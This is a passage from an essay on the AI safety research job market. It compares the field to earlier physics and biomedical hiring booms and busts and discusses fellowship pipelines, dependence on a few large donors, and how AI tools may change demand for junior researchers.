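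Freeman and Van Reenen explain the crash in hiring with the accelerator model, which economists use for business investment. A factory orders new machines when demand for its products rises. Once demand levels off, the factory already has enough machines, so it orders far fewer, although it is selling as much as ever. New hires in research are like the new machines. Hiring depends on how fast the budget is growing, so flat funding is enough to cause a shortage of jobs.

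A slower increase would have done less damage. *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009) reports that a group in Congress had originally wanted to double the budget over ten years, but the government chose five. The boom didn't cause all of young biologists' problems. The average age at which scientists won their first major NIH grant had already risen from 35 in 1970 to 37 in the mid-1980s, before the boom, and it reached nearly 43 by 2005.

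### Why universities kept training people

Freeman had studied the job market for physicists decades earlier, in *Supply and Salary Adjustments to the Changing Science Manpower Market* (1975). He became known for the cobweb model, which explains how booms and busts in training can follow each other. When employers want more scientists, pay rises and more students start a PhD. When those students graduate several years later, there are too many scientists and pay falls. Fewer students then start a PhD, which leads to a shortage some years after that.

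The model assumes that students judge a career by today's job market, although they will graduate into a different one. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013) tested this on the NIH boom. When pay for biomedical scientists rose by 1% relative to other careers, the number of new graduate students rose by about 3.4% in the same year. The students apparently didn't foresee that funding would stagnate, and many finished just as it did. The study covers only 12 years of data, so the 3.4% figure is uncertain.

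Suppose that a group of graduates is 10% too large and that this lowers pay by 2%. If the number of students starting changes by 3.4% for each 1% change in pay, 6.8% too few will start. When they graduate, pay rises, and the next group is 4.6% too large. The one after that is 3.1% too small, so the swing has shrunk to less than a third of its original size in three rounds. Those rounds would take 18 years if training is a six-year PhD, but only 18 months if it lasts six months. But if a 10% surplus lowered pay by 4% instead, each swing would be larger than the last.

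Pay is only part of the explanation, because a student also needs a funded place. Blume-Kohout and Clack found that each additional place paid for by the NIH brought in about one additional student that year. Similarly, federal funding for astronomy rose by more than 80% between 1982 and 1992, largely because of the Hubble Space Telescope, and the yearly number of new PhDs more than doubled. *The Production Rate and Employment of Ph.D. Astronomers* (Metcalfe, 2007) reports that the number of advertised jobs stayed about the same. By 1995 there were nearly six new PhDs for every tenure-track job.

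Kaiser doubts that the cobweb model explains the physics boom, because neither it nor its variants have ever accurately predicted the supply of and demand for scientists. Students may also look further ahead than the simple model assumes. In *The Engineering Labor Market* (2004), Ryoo and Rosen found that a model in which engineering students partly anticipate future demand fits the data reasonably well. But even people who look ahead can miss turning points, which a National Academies workshop report notes are usually much harder to forecast than long-term trends.

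Kaiser prefers to compare the boom to a speculative bubble. In the 1950s, two researchers published long, careful studies of Soviet education. Officials and newspapers drew on these studies to claim that the Soviet Union was training two to three times as many scientists and engineers as the United States. That ratio was based on degrees in engineering, agriculture and health, and left out science and mathematics. The United States had a two-to-one lead in physics.

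The claim nevertheless helped pass a 1958 law that paid for about 1,750 new graduate fellowships a year. At the time, American universities were producing about 2,500 PhDs a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences. In 1970, Gruner recalled in *Why There Is a Job Shortage* that everyone had thought demand for scientists was inexhaustible. People had even called for more research funding because research trained students, whether or not anyone urgently needed the results.

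AI safety has a milder version of this problem, because much of the evidence for its shortage of senior people comes from MATS.

Universities kept training researchers after the jobs ran out. Goodstein calls postdoc positions a holding tank that lets young researchers put off facing the job market for three to six years or more. American students noticed the change, and he writes that fewer of the best went to graduate school after 1970, but universities replaced them with students from abroad.

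### What a slowdown would do to AI safety

Most openings in AI safety are new positions, so a slowdown in growth would quickly affect applicants. The estimates in the third section assumed that the workforce grows by 40% a year and that another 10% of workers leave, so openings equal 50% of the workforce. If growth fell to 5%, openings would equal 15% of the workforce, a drop of 70%, even though the field would still be growing.

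The table uses the 2025 headcount of 1,100 workers and the 2,250 research fellowship places expected in 2026.

| Yearly growth | Openings | Openings per fellowship place |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 550 | 0.24 |
| 20% | 330 | 0.15 |
| 5% | 165 | 0.07 |
| 0% | 110 | 0.05 |

At 5% growth, AI safety would have fewer openings per graduate than engineering faculties, which have 0.12. With a workforce of 3,000, it would have somewhat more than they do, at 0.20. To keep today's ratio at 5% growth, programmes would have to cut places from 2,250 to 675.

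Growth of 40% a year can't continue for long. It would turn 1,100 people into 32,000 after ten years and 920,000 after twenty. But a gradual slowdown need not hurt applicants much. Suppose that growth falls by five percentage points a year, from 40% to 5%. Yearly openings would first rise from 550 to about 1,000, because a smaller percentage of a much larger workforce can still mean more jobs. They would then fall, but only to about 770 by the time growth reached 5%. Physicists and biologists suffered because growth in their fields stopped within a few years.

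In a slow-growing field, the number of openings depends mainly on how many people leave. US science and engineering faculties grew by only 1.3% a year from 1995 to 2010. After the government abolished mandatory retirement, professors stayed longer, and *Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering* estimates that this reduced hiring by about 20%. People in AI safety might also stay in their jobs longer if new ones became scarce. If 5% left each year instead of 10%, the 165 openings in the table would fall to 110.

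### How fast can training shrink?

PhD programmes can cut admissions quickly. Harvard recently halved admissions to its science PhDs in a single year, according to Harvard Magazine's *FAS Cuts Science Ph.D. Admissions By Half*. Of 45 biology programmes that answered a *Nature* survey, 40 had reduced their 2026–27 classes or planned to, as Becker's Hospital Review's *PhD programs shrink amid federal spending cuts* reports. Universities made these cuts because they were short of money, not because their graduates couldn't find academic jobs.

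When a PhD programme cuts admissions, the number of graduates doesn't fall until years later. If a six-year programme that admits 100 students a year halves its intake, about 100 a year will keep graduating until the smaller classes finish, because up to 600 people are already in training. A fellowship that takes 100 people a year in two rounds has only 50 in training at a time, so if it halves its next round, half as many people will finish within months.

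Fellows also know more about the job market they will enter, since someone who starts in June will be looking for work by September or soon after. But many people spend a year or more preparing to apply, and some leave their jobs to do it. A fellowship can cut its places in one round, but that doesn't reduce the number of people who have already committed to preparing.

Fellowships could also become a place to wait for a permanent job, as the postdoc is in academia. Most MATS fellows already get an extension, and some people take several fellowships in a row. In a slowdown, a funder might find it easier to pay for another six months than to fund a permanent job or tell someone to look elsewhere. The field would then seem to be employing its trainees while the queue for permanent jobs grew longer.

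### Dependence on a few fortunes

Physics depended on the Defense Department about as heavily as AI safety nonprofits now depend on Coefficient Giving. The foundation has directed about $7 billion to all its causes since 2014, nearly all of it from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, according to TNW. If the couple changed their priorities, the AI safety field could stop growing even while AI companies boomed.

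AI safety has lost a large donor before. In early 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a foundation financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, began making large grants, and some people left their jobs to start safety organisations. The exchange went bankrupt that November and the money disappeared, so those people had to compete for grants from the remaining funders. The field still grew a great deal over the next three years.

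New donors could soon make the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving, but most of their wealth is in AI companies. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. The company raised $81.3 billion from the listing and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). That money belongs to the company, so any charitable windfall will come from its shareholders and from shares it gives away.

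Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company has also promised at least 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund (Rao, 2026, *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*). At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 5% would be worth about $75 billion. The company will also match some employees' donations with up to three times the amount donated.

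None of this money is certain to reach AI safety. The founders' pledges are "voluntary, revocable" (Canelakes 2026). Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring, and charities working on global health and animal welfare are hoping for the money too. If the founders gave away a tenth of the pledged shares each year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would get about $1.1 billion a year, nearly as much as its established funders expected to give in 2026. If the share price halved, the field would get $560 million.

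The OpenAI Foundation is another very rich donor that has given little so far. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and the foundation gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Giving away 1% of the stake each year would provide about $1.7 billion annually, although only some of that would go to AI safety.

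Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. TNW traces this figure to an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion for charity and will give away 10% of it a year. If AI shares fell, the budget for checking AI systems would probably shrink. TNW warns that this would happen just when checking was most needed, but shares might fall because AI was improving more slowly than investors had hoped, which would make safety work less urgent.

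A fall in AI shares would hurt applicants in several ways at once. Donors would have less to give, and AI companies might cut their safety teams. Companies would also hire fewer machine-learning engineers, and those jobs are the main reason that failing to get a safety job does applicants so little harm now. Physicists faced a similar combination of setbacks around 1970, when the government was cutting research funding and the economy was weakening.

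Donors can reduce the risk by selling shares while prices are high, since a foundation that holds cash can keep paying after a crash. Grants that last two or three years, like some of Coefficient Giving's largest in 2026, also protect existing staff for a while, but they do less for applicants, because a worried employer usually stops hiring long before it lays anyone off. Freeman and Van Reenen suggested that research grants include extra money for universities to keep in reserve and use to support researchers when funding levelled off. Funders of AI safety nonprofits could do the same.

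### AI and the work of junior researchers

A slowdown would reduce jobs for everyone, while AI could reduce jobs for beginners even if the field kept growing. The employers that MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years. They expected to need more people with research judgement, who can choose good questions, design useful experiments and tell whether a result is sound. They also said that experienced engineers got more out of AI tools because they noticed badly designed code that juniors accepted.

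Teams at some of the leading AI companies told MATS that the way they worked had changed completely in three years, and that they were moving towards AI agents that build entire features without help. A junior engineer might once have learned the job by building some of those features.

Most of the technical organisations interviewed mainly wanted people who could run day-to-day experiments quickly. They expected people who can start entirely new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of those experiments. Someone who trains for today's jobs may therefore find that employers want something else a few years later, as physics students did.

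These are forecasts, and research judgement may not stay scarce either. Choosing the next experiment on a set task is easier to practise and score than inventing a new method. AI may therefore learn the easier kinds of judgement sooner, which are the kinds a promising beginner might have hoped to start with.

Nobody seems to have measured whether safety employers have hired fewer juniors because of AI. Only 6% of the jobs in the June 2026 snapshot were open to people early in their careers, but a shortage of supervisors could explain that just as well.

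### Fewer junior posts, or larger teams?

AI tools could also help beginners by making them easier to supervise. Suppose a senior researcher has 12 hours a week for supervision and each junior needs four, so the team has room for three. If AI tools answered half the juniors' questions, each would need only two hours and the team would have room for six. The queue for supervisors would move twice as fast, provided the employer could pay the extra salaries.

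But the senior researcher could also spend those 12 hours directing AI agents. Suppose a junior working without AI produces one unit of useful research for every four hours of supervision, and agents produce two units for the same four hours. In a week, the senior researcher gets three units from three juniors or six from the agents, and so has little reason to hire juniors. If each junior can direct agents well enough to produce three units with the same four hours of supervision, the total is nine, and the juniors are worth hiring again.

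The outcome therefore depends on whether a beginner with AI tools produces more per hour of senior attention than the tools do alone. Employers in the MATS interviews complained that beginners accept faulty work from agents. If they do, the senior researcher has to check both the beginner and the agent. Beginners who can find an agent's mistakes save the senior researcher time, and programmes could train and test fellows for this skill.

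Spending on AI also leaves less money for hiring people. A nonprofit with $6 million a year could employ 30 researchers at $200,000 each if it had no other expenses. If each researcher also used $100,000 worth of AI a year, it could employ only 20. A funder that wants the most research for its money might therefore increase its budget every year without paying for many more people.

An employer that hires no juniors saves supervision time now but has nobody to promote to senior researcher in three years. Employers already have a reason to leave training to others, and AI makes that more tempting because it can do the juniors' work in the meantime. If many employers do this and AI still can't replace senior researchers, the shortage of supervisors will get worse, and beginners will compete for very few training posts. If AI does learn to do senior work, employers will need fewer supervisors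 and fewer juniors to replace them.
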